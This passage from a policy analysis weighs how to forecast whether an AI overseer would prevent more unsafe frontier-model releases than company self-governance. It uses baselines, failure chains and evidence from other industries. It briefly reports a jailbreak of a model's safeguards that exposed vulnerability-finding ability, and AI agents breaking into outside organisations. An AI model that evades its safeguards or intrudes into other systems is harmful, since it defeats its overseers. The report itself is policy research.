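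A legal duty can also be struck down or overridden. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them. If a state duty stops 10 unsafe releases in 100 and has a 70 percent chance of surviving until 2028, the baseline should count 7 of those releases as stopped. The other 3 could fairly be credited to a federal bill that secured the duty.

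Some readers will want to know what all AI safety laws achieve together, compared with having none. A world without these laws is a legitimate second baseline if the analyst uses it for costs as well as benefits. A sponsor who measures a bill's benefits against a world without state laws, but its costs against the present one, makes the bill look better by combining the higher estimate of benefits with the lower estimate of costs.

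### Promises that are not yet law

The baseline must also include promises that companies have made but may not keep. Four voluntary schemes of this kind appeared in the second half of 2026 or just before it.

The oldest is the executive order of June 2026, under which companies can share models with federal evaluators before release. Koonin notes that the order expressly rules out being read as authority for compulsory licensing or approval, so a forecaster should not assume that the voluntary tests will become mandatory on their own. The order may also have added little testing, because CAISI already had agreements with five of the leading developers.

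On 29 September the president and six technology companies signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. These had no timetable until officials met the companies on 3 December. According to Reuters, the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will monitor their models for unexpected access to other systems. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. By then the companies also "will aim to" have an independent committee of the board review their compliance, which is a weaker promise than the others. The companies at the meeting were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord therefore covers xAI, which has one of the worst safety records among developers, and any real change there would matter more than another audit at Anthropic.

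OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning an industry body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces it to Hassabis's proposal in July. But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies now intend to run it without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Nobody has said how it would punish a member. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel". If he is right, the baseline should include the harm to competition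 as well as the gain in safety.

Gomez's company did sign the Paris call for AI safety and security in November, along with nine other AI companies and six governments. The Canadian technology site BetaKit reports that the companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut systems down when things go wrong. The signers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, but not Google, Meta or the American and Chinese governments. It is unclear who would enforce the promises. Mistral had not published a safety framework when Stelling and colleagues looked in 2025, so the call may change more at Mistral than at the companies that were already inviting testers.

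These schemes overlap, so adding up their effects would overstate the improvement. A single auditor at OpenAI could satisfy the accord, meet the Authority's standards and count as independent testing under the Paris call. The RPC asks ministries to explain why they include any policy that might not happen, and a forecaster can do the same here by giving each scheme a probability and estimating what it would add to the others. The Authority does not exist yet and has no announced penalties, so its contribution should probably be small at first.

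### When self-governance depends on the threat of a law

The RPC lets a baseline include what businesses would do anyway, but only if their action is truly voluntary. In 2020 Britain's coastguard agency proposed rules on ships' ballast water, which can carry invasive species. The agency put the net cost to business at zero, reasoning that shipping companies would follow an international convention anyway. The RPC objected that companies would act only because of the convention, and the estimate rose to £7.4 million a year. An AI company may likewise hire an auditor to keep Congress from passing a bill. The hiring is then partly an effect of the bill, even though the bill has not passed.

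John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett worked out the logic in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), a study of why companies reduce pollution before any law makes them. Their model has three stages:

1. Companies choose how much to clean up voluntarily.
2. Citizens see the result and decide whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning costs them time and money.
3. If they campaign, both sides lobby, and the government passes a law whose strictness reflects the pressure from each. If they don't, the voluntary effort stands.

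A simplified version fits the grid. Let L be the number of unsafe releases in 100 that a law would stop, V the number that companies stop voluntarily, and c the cost of a campaign, in the same units. Citizens campaign only if

L − V > c

Companies can therefore prevent a law by raising V to L − c. Suppose L is 50, c is 10, and the companies would stop 30 unsafe releases anyway, for reasons such as reputation and fear of lawsuits. They will then raise V to 40, because stopping 40 is cheaper than obeying a law that stops 50, and they avoid lobbying costs.

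These are the grid's figures for P and S. In the model, the lead is 10 because the companies do just enough to make a law not worth fighting for. The threat of legislation produces the narrow gap, so the gap doesn't show that the threat was unnecessary. If campaigning became so difficult that c rose to 20 or more, V would fall back to 30.

The model also supports an argument for self-governance. Citizens who fight for the law gain 50 and lose 10 in the fight, which leaves them with 40, the same as they get from voluntary action without a fight. The companies are better off with voluntary action. But this argument requires citizens to see how much the companies are doing, and with AI they mostly can't. A company that appears to stop 40 unsafe releases but stops only 30 will prevent the fight at less expense.

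Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested their idea on American factories' releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut releases more where membership was higher. This is reasonable evidence, though places with many conservationists probably also have more customers and employees who dislike pollution and would pressure companies even if no law were possible.

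AI companies' behaviour in 2026 is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February, when the federal government was hostile to regulation, and the accord, the planned Authority and the Paris call came after Congress began to consider several bills. However, over those months the models also became more dangerous and AI agents broke into outside organisations, either of which could have prompted the new promises. Stan reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight for the Authority, and went ahead without it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration. They may have gone ahead because they wanted standards for their own sake, or because they still hoped to prevent Congress from legislating.

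OpenAI and Anthropic have also asked for binding rules, which the companies in the model would never do. They may want a law that restrains their rivals, or expect one anyway and hope to influence it. Analysts should therefore estimate the effect of the threat of regulation separately for each company. It may be small at Anthropic and large at a developer that does only what it thinks necessary to avoid attention. The threat also applies to the whole industry, so each company has a reason to leave the effort to the others. A standards body with real penalties would weaken that incentive.

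The threat of regulation affects both sides of the comparison. Sacks argued that the leading companies could slow down without new regulation, but their willingness may depend on regulation remaining likely. Suppose researchers measured S, the number of unsafe releases stopped without the proposal, at 40, but it would fall to 30 if legislators rejected every proposal and the threat disappeared. The comparison should then use 30. Adopting a proposal can also change P, the number stopped with the proposal, because companies that no longer have a law to prevent may drop some voluntary work that goes beyond it. Suppose an analyst reached P = 50 by adding the law's duties to everything the companies now do. If the companies then abandon work that was stopping 4 unsafe releases, P is 46, and the proposal leads by 46 − 30 = 16 instead of 50 − 40 = 10. If they abandon work that was stopping 25, P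 is 25, and the proposal stops 5 fewer unsafe releases than self-governance.

Rejecting one bill doesn't mean rejecting all of them. State legislators introduced some 370 AI measures in 2026, by Koonin's count, and a committee that turns down a weak federal bill while drafting a better one may even increase the pressure on companies. A federal statute that cancelled state laws and put nothing in their place would do the most to remove that pressure. The baseline should also include the chance that a different law passes. If a rival bill that would also move the companies from 40 to 50 has a 30 percent chance of passing by 2028, and they otherwise stay at 40, the baseline is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 = 43.

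### Three paths to 2028

Three baselines are better than one because so much is uncertain. In the improving baseline, the voluntary schemes gain effective auditors and penalties, and careless developers catch up with careful ones. In the steady baseline, companies keep roughly their present habits, and their compliance with new deadlines is mostly nominal. In the eroding baseline, companies weaken their promises under competition, as happened with several pledges to pause.

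Suppose, using invented figures, that self-governance stops 52, 40 or 28 of every 100 unsafe releases in 2028, depending on the path. How this affects the case for a proposal depends on how the overseer works. One kind of overseer replaces the companies' judgement with its own and stops 50 of the 100 whatever they do. Another reviews the releases that the companies have let through and catches a sixth of the unsafe ones.

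| Path | Self-governance in 2028 | Overseer that replaces the companies' judgement | Its lead | Overseer that reviews what they let through | Its lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 52 | 50 | −2 | 60 | 8 |
| Steady | 40 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Eroding | 28 | 50 | 22 | 40 | 12 |

A forecaster who expects improvement and one who expects erosion could agree to support the reviewing overseer, because it does better on every path. They would disagree about the replacement overseer. The replacement also protects less well against erosion, because it lets through 60 unsafe releases on the eroding path, while the reviewing overseer lets through 50.

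Events over the next few months should help to tell the paths apart.

| What to watch | Improving | Steady | Eroding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors under the accord, due 31 December 2026 | Companies name them and publish what they may see | Companies hire them and say little more | Some companies miss the date without explanation |
| Board reviews, due 31 January 2027 | A committee reports a fault and the company fixes it | Committees meet and report compliance | Companies postpone the reviews |
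| The Standards Authority, early 2027 | It opens with penalties and members beyond the three founders | It opens without penalties | It never opens, or a founder leaves |
| Safety frameworks | Companies name the test results that would make them stop | They make minor revisions | They make more promises conditional on what rivals do |
| Testing before release | Outsiders get more time and access | Nothing changes | Testers get less time when a rival is about to launch |

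Meeting the early deadlines would be weak evidence, because hiring an auditor is easy and companies would probably do it on two of the three paths. If they had a 95 percent chance of meeting the December deadline on the improving path and 85 percent on the steady one, their success would hardly help distinguish those two paths. An audit that delays a profitable release would be much more informative. So would a company's behaviour after a setback for regulation. If Congress abandons its AI bills in 2027 but the companies keep their auditors and still give outsiders early access, the threat of regulation influenced them less than the theory suggests.

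## Estimate how the proposal would operate once adopted

The proposed overseer's performance in practice, P, is harder to forecast than the 2028 baseline because nobody has seen the overseer at work. To estimate P, it helps to follow one dangerous model and work out what would have to happen for the overseer to stop it.

### The chain

Suppose a company's own staff have let the model through. The overseer will prevent the release only if the answer to all five of these questions is yes:

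1. Enactment: did the legislature pass the proposal with the necessary powers intact?
2. Coverage: do the rules apply to this model?
3. Detection: does the overseer recognise the danger?
4. Action: does it act in time?
5. Compliance: does the company do what the overseer orders?

The model is released if any of the five answers is no, so the chances multiply. If each answer has a 70 percent chance of being yes, all five will be yes only about 17 percent of the time. In the last section's example, the reviewing overseer caught a sixth of the unsafe releases that companies let through, which raised the total stopped from 40 in 100 to 50. Even that modest gain requires about a 70 percent chance of a yes on each of the five questions.

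Multiplication also shows which links are most worth improving. Raising a link from 30 to 40 percent increases the final result by a third, while raising one from 80 to 90 percent increases it by only an eighth. A bill's sponsors may spend months debating penalties even though the overseer's main difficulty will be recognising a dangerous model.

Each chance must be conditional, which means that it assumes a yes to all the questions before it:

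Chance of stopping the model = Pr(enactment) × Pr(coverage | enactment) × Pr(detection | coverage) × Pr(action | detection) × Pr(compliance | action)

The bar means "given". Using overall averages instead can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of all dangerous models come from open companies, where the overseer detects 90 percent of dangers and the company obeys 90 percent of orders. The other half come from secretive companies, where both figures are 30 percent. Detection and compliance each average 60 percent, and multiplying these averages gives 36 percent. But the true figure is 45 percent, because most of the models that the overseer detects come from the companies that obey. Averages can also give a figure that is too high, because the models that most need stopping may be the most valuable, and an agency that is firm about small matters may hesitate to stop them.

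Four familiar hazards each weaken more than one link.

| Hazard | Links it weakens | How |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Enactment, coverage, action | Lobbyists get powers removed or thresholds moved; officials who hope for industry jobs hesitate |
| Too few staff | Detection, action | Testers miss things, and reviews wait in a queue |
| Secrecy | Detection, action | Companies withhold records; officials can't publish classified evidence to justify an order |
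| Lawsuits | Enactment, action, compliance | A court strikes down the law or suspends an order, or a company delays while it appeals |

### Enactment

California's legislature first passed a strict bill, S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on auditors and on the operators of large computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed S.B. 53, by the same senator, which had no shutdown requirement or duties for cluster operators. California and New York both dropped mandatory outside evaluation from their bills before their governors signed them, and CSIS reports that New York's RAISE Act also lost whistleblower protection and a ban on deploying models that pose too great a risk.

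The duties that survived amendment in these bills were mostly things the leading companies already did, and the powers that were removed would have let outsiders interfere with a release. Some amendments did strengthen the bills. New York's final changes added loss of control over AI to the list of risks, and both states lowered the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50. The federal proposal was weakened in the same way. The Hoover Institution paper recounts that President Trump withdrew a more ambitious draft because he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI, and only the voluntary testing scheme of June 2026 remained.

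Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois kept compulsory outside evaluation, and none has a shutdown power. A forecaster could start from those counts, giving outside evaluation about a one-in-three chance and a shutdown power a much lower one, and then adjust for what has changed, such as that the companies now ask for binding rules and the public has seen AI agents break into outside organisations. But three states are a tiny sample, and they are not independent. CSIS suggests that after S.B. 53 passed in its milder form, other states quickly settled on the same terms.

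A law can also pass with its powers intact but start late. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due two years later. In 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. These duties don't specifically concern frontier models, so the delay is evidence more about legislative deadlines than about frontier oversight. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models did start on time, but the European Commission gained the power to fine companies only a few months ago, too recently to show how it will treat one that refuses to cooperate.

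A campaigner choosing which bill to support needs to include the chance that the bill is enacted in the estimate, but a legislator voting on a final text can leave it out, since the vote itself decides that. If the bill fails, the result is the baseline rather than zero, because the companies will still stop some unsafe releases themselves.

### Coverage and detection

Newsom said in his veto message that S.B. 1047 could give the public a false sense of security, because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later dropped the bill's lower threshold for fine-tuned models (existing models that a developer has trained further) and added a revenue test for developers. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to CSIS, as of May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models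 above that threshold (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, which the EU's rules would also cover.

Mythos, the model that alarmed the White House that spring, was not among the three. Outsiders may simply have been unable to estimate how much computing went into it, but an overseer that relies on a company's own figures has the same difficulty. Computing thresholds are also becoming a worse guide to danger. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that they ignore computing done after training. A model trained with 10²⁴ calculations may be able to match one trained with 10²⁶ if it is given longer to work on each question.

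*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether four common kinds of AI regulation are technically and institutionally feasible. A rule is technically feasible if experts agree on a method for doing what it requires, and institutionally feasible if the government has the capacity to carry it out. The paper leaves out political feasibility, so its analysis begins after enactment.

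| Kind of regulation | Technical difficulty | Institutional difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Some of the required information may be impossible to collect | The agency needs experts to check what companies disclose |
| Registration of models or developers | The criteria for registering may not track risk | Large numbers of registrations, evasion, and coordination between agencies |
| Licensing | It is hard to define a safe model without knowing how people will use it | Supervising licence holders and enforcing the terms |
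| Auditing | Auditors lack uniform criteria that they can apply | Auditors may not stay independent of the companies they audit |

Licensing may take the longest to set up. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a short version of the same work, estimates that creating a dedicated agency and clear standards for testing models before release would take months, if not years.

Guha and colleagues also warn that a rule can work as intended and still fail to address the harm. In their example, if a chatbot only repeats what Wikipedia says about biological weapons, restricting chatbots will do little, and controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials may do more. The example is weaker now, because by 2025 several developers could no longer rule out that their models gave novices meaningful help. For any proposal, it still helps to ask how much danger a model would add,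 because blocking the model can reduce danger by only that much.

Government testing provides the best evidence so far on detection. Britain launched its testing body in 2023 with £100 million, while Congress set aside at most $10 million in 2024 for the office that is now CAISI. These starting budgets show how serious each government was at first, not what either body can do today. Both bodies depend on companies for access to unreleased models.

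In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Within three days of the launch, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a narrower jailbreak, which got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities.

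It is unclear whether the testers missed anything dangerous. Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", but Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that one demonstration in the Amazon report showed how to exploit a vulnerability, and that every model the company tried could reproduce it, including some of its own older ones. It also reports that CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the company's account of CAISI's opinion is accurate, the government's technical staff seem to have been less alarmed than the officials who gave the order.

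The dispute was hard to settle because no agreed standard exists for how serious a jailbreak is. Without one, an overseer may find many faults and not know which justify stopping a model. Anthropic is now drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. These criteria are sensible, but if governments adopt them, companies will have written the test that decides when a government may intervene. Capture can then occur at the detection link even if no one lobbies an inspector.

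### Action and compliance

The Fable case is also the best available evidence on whether a government can act quickly. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own staff, could use either model. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to the R Street Institute, it did so by midnight.

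The government could move this fast because the power it used requires almost no procedure. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the Commerce Department can tell a single company by letter that it needs an export licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that new regulations normally need. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

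The speed of the decision reduced its quality. Just Security notes that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, and Anthropic says that the letter gave no specific account of the danger. The legal basis was also doubtful. People use Fable over the internet, and the model never leaves Anthropic's servers. Export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of American software, which is why the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog adds that Lutnick imposed the licence on the models themselves, without identifying the controlled information that a foreigner might get from them.

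A court might therefore have suspended the order if a company had challenged it. Anthropic instead complied and negotiated, and the government lifted the controls after 18 days, probably sooner than a court could have settled the question. A forecaster should not assume that the next company will also comply and negotiate.

Anthropic complied that night, but it had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. This is some evidence for giving an overseer legal powers, since an order achieved in hours what requests had not. It helped that both models ran on the company's own computers. Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people have copies that an order to the developer cannot switch off.

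The order's value depends on whether the danger was real. If Anthropic is right, the government took a safe product away from hundreds of millions of people, by the company's count, and Mythos 5 away from the partners who were using it to defend computer systems. Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign employees could also have kept some of the people best able to fix the fault from working on it. Such an error would belong in the separate grid for safe releases that an overseer wrongly blocks. Rozenshtein also reports that the government had no plans to control other companies' models with similar abilities. An overseer that singles out one company has a coverage problem even if it acts quickly, and invites suspicion that it acted for political reasons.

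The episode produced some lasting changes. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects forbidden requests, and says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, along with staff to help the testers. All this happened under existing law, so it belongs in the baseline. If a bill replaced the power Lutnick used with a fairer procedure, the estimate should count better decisions as a benefit and slower decisions as a drawback.

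### Correcting for optimism

Sponsors who estimate each link honestly will still tend to guess too high, because they imagine the ways a plan could work more readily than the ways it could fail. Governments have procedures to correct for this. In guidance accompanying its Green Book, the British Treasury drew on a 2002 review of 50 large public projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald. The Treasury told officials to add up to 24 percent to the estimated cost of an ordinary building and up to 4 percent to the estimated time. For equipment and development projects, which include new technology, the upper limits were 200 percent and 54 percent. Officials started at the upper limit and could reduce it only to the extent that they showed they had dealt with the usual causes of overruns.

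Reference-class forecasting applies the same idea more generally. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky observed that people plan by picturing the case at hand and forget how similar cases turned out. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned this into a procedure: the forecaster chooses a reference class (a set of similar past cases), finds the spread of their results, and places the new project within it. For the British transport ministry, he calculated that a rail project's budget had to be raised by 40 percent to have an even chance of covering the cost, and by 57 percent to have an 80 percent chance.

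These methods can be applied to the FRONTIER Act, under which the first verifier's report might arrive two years after enactment. Adding 54 percent makes that 37 months. The EU's main high-risk duties slipped from 24 months after the law took effect to 40, an overrun of 67 percent, and the same overrun here would also mean 40 months. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, the first report would then arrive in 2030, so a comparison of conditions in 2028 should count no benefit from the verifiers. Neither percentage comes from a good reference class, since the first is for equipment and the second is from a single law. Still, they are reason to doubt a date that assumes every step will take the shortest possible time.

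There is a better record for the effects of regulation. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compares agencies' predictions for 25 environmental and workplace-safety rules, most of them American, with the findings of later studies. It counts a prediction as accurate if the result fell within the prediction's stated margin of error or within 25 percent of the predicted value.

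| What the agency predicted | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

(The paper's abstract gives six rules whose total cost was higher than predicted, but its table and text both give two.)

Agencies overestimated costs partly because companies found cheaper ways to comply. Equipment at power stations removed about 95 percent of sulphur dioxide, compared with a forecast of 80 to 85 percent. Officials setting a limit for one toxic chemical in cattle expected farmers to have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers changed their practices and destroyed three.

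Other rules cost less than expected because they accomplished less. After a 1976 rule on coke ovens, the industry spent far less than the agency had forecast, mainly because many plants didn't fully comply. Repairs under a federal vehicle inspection programme, however, cost slightly more than expected and reduced emissions by much less. If a frontier developer spends little on obeying a new law, it may have found an inexpensive way to comply or it may not be fully complying, and its spending alone won't show which.

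The British guidance tells officials to raise their cost estimates, while the American record suggests that agencies' estimates are already too high. Harrington and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives. An agency and its contractors want their project to go ahead, so neither wants to draw attention to rising costs. Companies facing a new rule have the opposite interest, and they complain loudly if the agency underestimates what it will cost them. For an AI proposal, it therefore makes sense to raise the estimates of the money and time needed to set up the overseer, but not to add the same percentage to companies' compliance costs.

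The estimate of expected benefits should be lowered modestly. Agencies overestimated the reduction for nine rules and underestimated it for four. Resources for the Future, the research institute that published the 1999 paper, later reviewed another 22 cases. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, regulators had overestimated benefits by at least 25 percent in 10 of them, were about right in six and underestimated benefits in six. Both sets include only rules that researchers chose to study, and neither count gives the average size of the error.

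How much a 25 percent overestimate matters depends on whether the overseer adds to the companies' judgement or replaces it. Suppose companies now stop 40 of every 100 unsafe releases. If the overseer reviews the releases that companies let through, and its sponsor predicts that it will stop 10 more, it would actually stop 8 more. If it replaces the companies' judgement, and its sponsor predicts that it will stop 50, it would actually stop 40, which is no improvement.

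Choosing among proposals adds another bias. Harrington and colleagues describe a "winner's curse" in public projects, where officials who choose the components with the lowest estimated costs tend to choose those whose costs they have most underestimated. Similarly, a legislator who compares five AI bills and picks the one with the highest predicted benefit has probably picked one whose benefit was overestimated. Having the same people estimate all five by the same method reduces this bias but does not remove it.

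The chain and the reference class are two ways of estimating the same thing, so nobody should apply both discounts in full. If the estimate for each link already accounts for weak compliance and missed deadlines, a further cut for optimism counts those failures twice. It is better to make the two estimates separately and, if they disagree, look for the reason.

### Do the discounts doom every reform?

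This method can make any plan look hopeless if related steps are treated as independent. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance of clearing each, which multiplies to about 2 percent, and Trump won the nomination. Clearing the early hurdles was a sign that he would clear the later ones, so the later chances should have been higher. A critic can make an AI bill look hopeless in the same way by splitting its work into twenty steps and giving each a cautious 80 percent chance, which leaves about 1 percent overall. If detection and action usually succeed or fail together, they should count as one step.

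The chain also leaves out second chances to detect a danger. Suppose an overseer's test has a 50 percent chance of recognising a dangerous model, and a protected channel for employees to report dangers has the same chance of revealing it. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5², or 75 percent, which raises the result of the whole chain by half. Running the same test twice would add much less, because a dangerous model that passes once will probably pass again. The Amazon report was a second chance because it came from outside the official testing.

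The same questions apply to self-governance. A company's managers must adopt a policy and keep it, the policy must cover the model, staff must detect the danger, managers must stop the release, and everyone must obey. Companies have an advantage on several of these because they can change a policy in a week, have full access to the model, and don't have to go to court to enforce a chief executive's decision. Their main weakness is in stopping the release, because the people who would stop it would also lose the revenue.

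If the estimate of S is based on the companies' conduct, it already includes these failures and needs no further discount, but plans for better self-governance do need one. The Standards Authority planned for 2027 is as much a proposal as any bill, and it still has no announced penalties. Someone who expects a new regulator to disappoint but assumes the Authority will work as promised makes a nirvana comparison in favour of the companies.

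Institutions also improve. In Harrington's sample, agencies overestimated the reduction in pollution or exposure for four of the five federal rules from before 1981, when the White House began to review such forecasts more closely. They overestimated it for five of the 13 later rules and were accurate for seven. If an AI overseer's chance of detecting a danger rose from 50 to 70 percent over three years and nothing else changed, it would stop 40 percent more unsafe releases. A legislature can help by letting the overseer update its thresholds and paying for a review of its results. Harrington and colleagues point out that agencies have little reason to study their own past predictions and may find the answers embarrassing, so without that funding the review may never happen.

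An estimate that allows for the overseer learning from experience should also allow for companies doing so, often faster. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within weeks of the Amazon report, while a legislature may need years to amend a statute, and the amendment may remove some of the overseer's powers. An overseer that misses a model which helps criminals commit fraud can do better next time, but later improvement can't undo an irreversible catastrophe. If that is the danger, the comparison should rely mostly on the estimate for the overseer's first years.

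## Test the estimates against other industries

Both estimates, P for the overseer and S for the companies, still involve a lot of guesswork. Other industries have tried most of the arrangements that people now propose for AI, and researchers have measured some of the results. If a forecaster expects voluntary standards to stop half of all unsafe AI releases, and similar standards have achieved little elsewhere, the forecaster needs a reason to think AI will be different.

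However, history offers enough cases to support almost any conclusion. An advocate of regulation can cite the safety of air travel, and an opponent can answer with the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. A defender of self-governance can cite nuclear power, where operators inspect one another. All three examples are real, but each speaker chose one already knowing the outcome.

### Choose the cases before the results

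To guard against this, a forecaster should write down what makes a case relevant before looking up any results. Five questions matter most for AI oversight:

- How visible are failures? Everyone hears about a plane crash, so customers and courts can punish the company. A hidden danger may cost the company nothing for years.
- How many companies are there? A dozen companies can watch one another, and one overseer can watch them all, but it may hesitate to shut down one of so few.
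- Does one company's accident hurt the others? If so, they have a reason to police each other.
- Who chooses and pays the inspector?
- Does a government stand behind the rules? An industry body has more influence over its members if someone can close their businesses.

| Case | Visible failures? | How many companies? | Does one failure hurt the rest? | Who pays the inspector? | Government behind the rules? |
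|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI today | Some | About a dozen | Probably, through public opinion and new laws | The company, if it invites one | Partly, through state and EU law |
| Chemical industry's Responsible Care | Accidents, yes; pollution, only if someone measures it | About 180 members | Yes, through reputation | Nobody inspected until 2005 | Not behind the programme's own rules |
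| Nuclear operators' institute | Major accidents, yes | A few dozen | Yes, severely | The operators jointly | Yes |
| Pollution audits in Gujarat | Only if someone measures | Hundreds | Hardly | The plant; in an experiment, a central fund | Yes |
| Workplace inspections in California | Injuries, mostly | Many thousands | Hardly | The state | Yes |
| Airliner certification | Yes | Two main manufacturers | Somewhat | The manufacturer employs many of the people who check its designs | Yes |
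| FINRA | Fraud can stay hidden for years | More than 3,000 | Somewhat | Members, through fees | Yes |
| Credit ratings | Only when borrowers default | Three large agencies, many borrowers | Hardly, until 2008 | The borrower | Yes, since official rules relied on the ratings |

Anyone who chooses the 737 MAX as a test case already knows what happened to it, and that can bias the choice. The remedy is to include cases whose results nobody remembers. Here that means every airliner that the FAA has certified with the manufacturer's help, most of which have flown safely.

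The best measurements of oversight's effects come from the industries least like AI. Researchers can compare hundreds of chemical plants or workplaces, where injuries and emissions are common enough to count. The nuclear power and airliner industries resemble AI more closely because they have few companies and rare disasters, but for the same reasons nobody has measured the effects of their oversight nearly as well. A forecaster needs both kinds of case and should treat neither as decisive.

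### The chemical industry's voluntary code

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American public came to distrust chemical companies. The companies responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that their trade association made a condition of membership. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox describe a programme with more than 100 management practices but no required level of pollution. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

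King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using the toxic emissions reports that American law requires from factories. Their data cover 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, calculated what a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that.

The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but most of the acceleration came from companies outside Responsible Care. Once the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. A before-and-after comparison of the whole industry would have missed this difference and made the programme look like a success. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own past, to allow for lasting differences between companies, the members'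 disadvantage in relative emissions was no longer statistically significant. They are therefore more confident that the programme did not help than that it did harm.

Members had also been dirtier than similar companies from the start. If they joined because they found pollution hard to reduce and wanted advice, their slow progress was not the programme's fault. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) dealt with this by looking for pressures that would push a company to join without directly affecting the plant under study. Suppose officials in New Jersey force a company to clean up its plant there. The company then finds it cheaper to join Responsible Care, and all its plants become members, including one in Louisiana that the officials have no authority over. If membership works, the Louisiana plant should become cleaner too.

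Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership in the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with statistically equivalent plants. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact figure. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, reports no average change in pollution per employee and finds a rise of 7 to 9 percent in toxic air pollution only in some versions of the analysis. None of these studies finds that the programme reduced pollution on average.

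King and Lenox suggest how a voluntary code could make matters worse. Membership makes companies look alike, so campaigners can't easily tell which ones to pressure, and a company that has an accident can say it was following accepted practice. Once the pressure eases, the company may make less effort.

The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A different method, which matched members with similar non-members, also showed a reduction, but of only 0.66 per 100 plants. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, define a reportable accident as one that kills somebody or puts at least three people in hospital.

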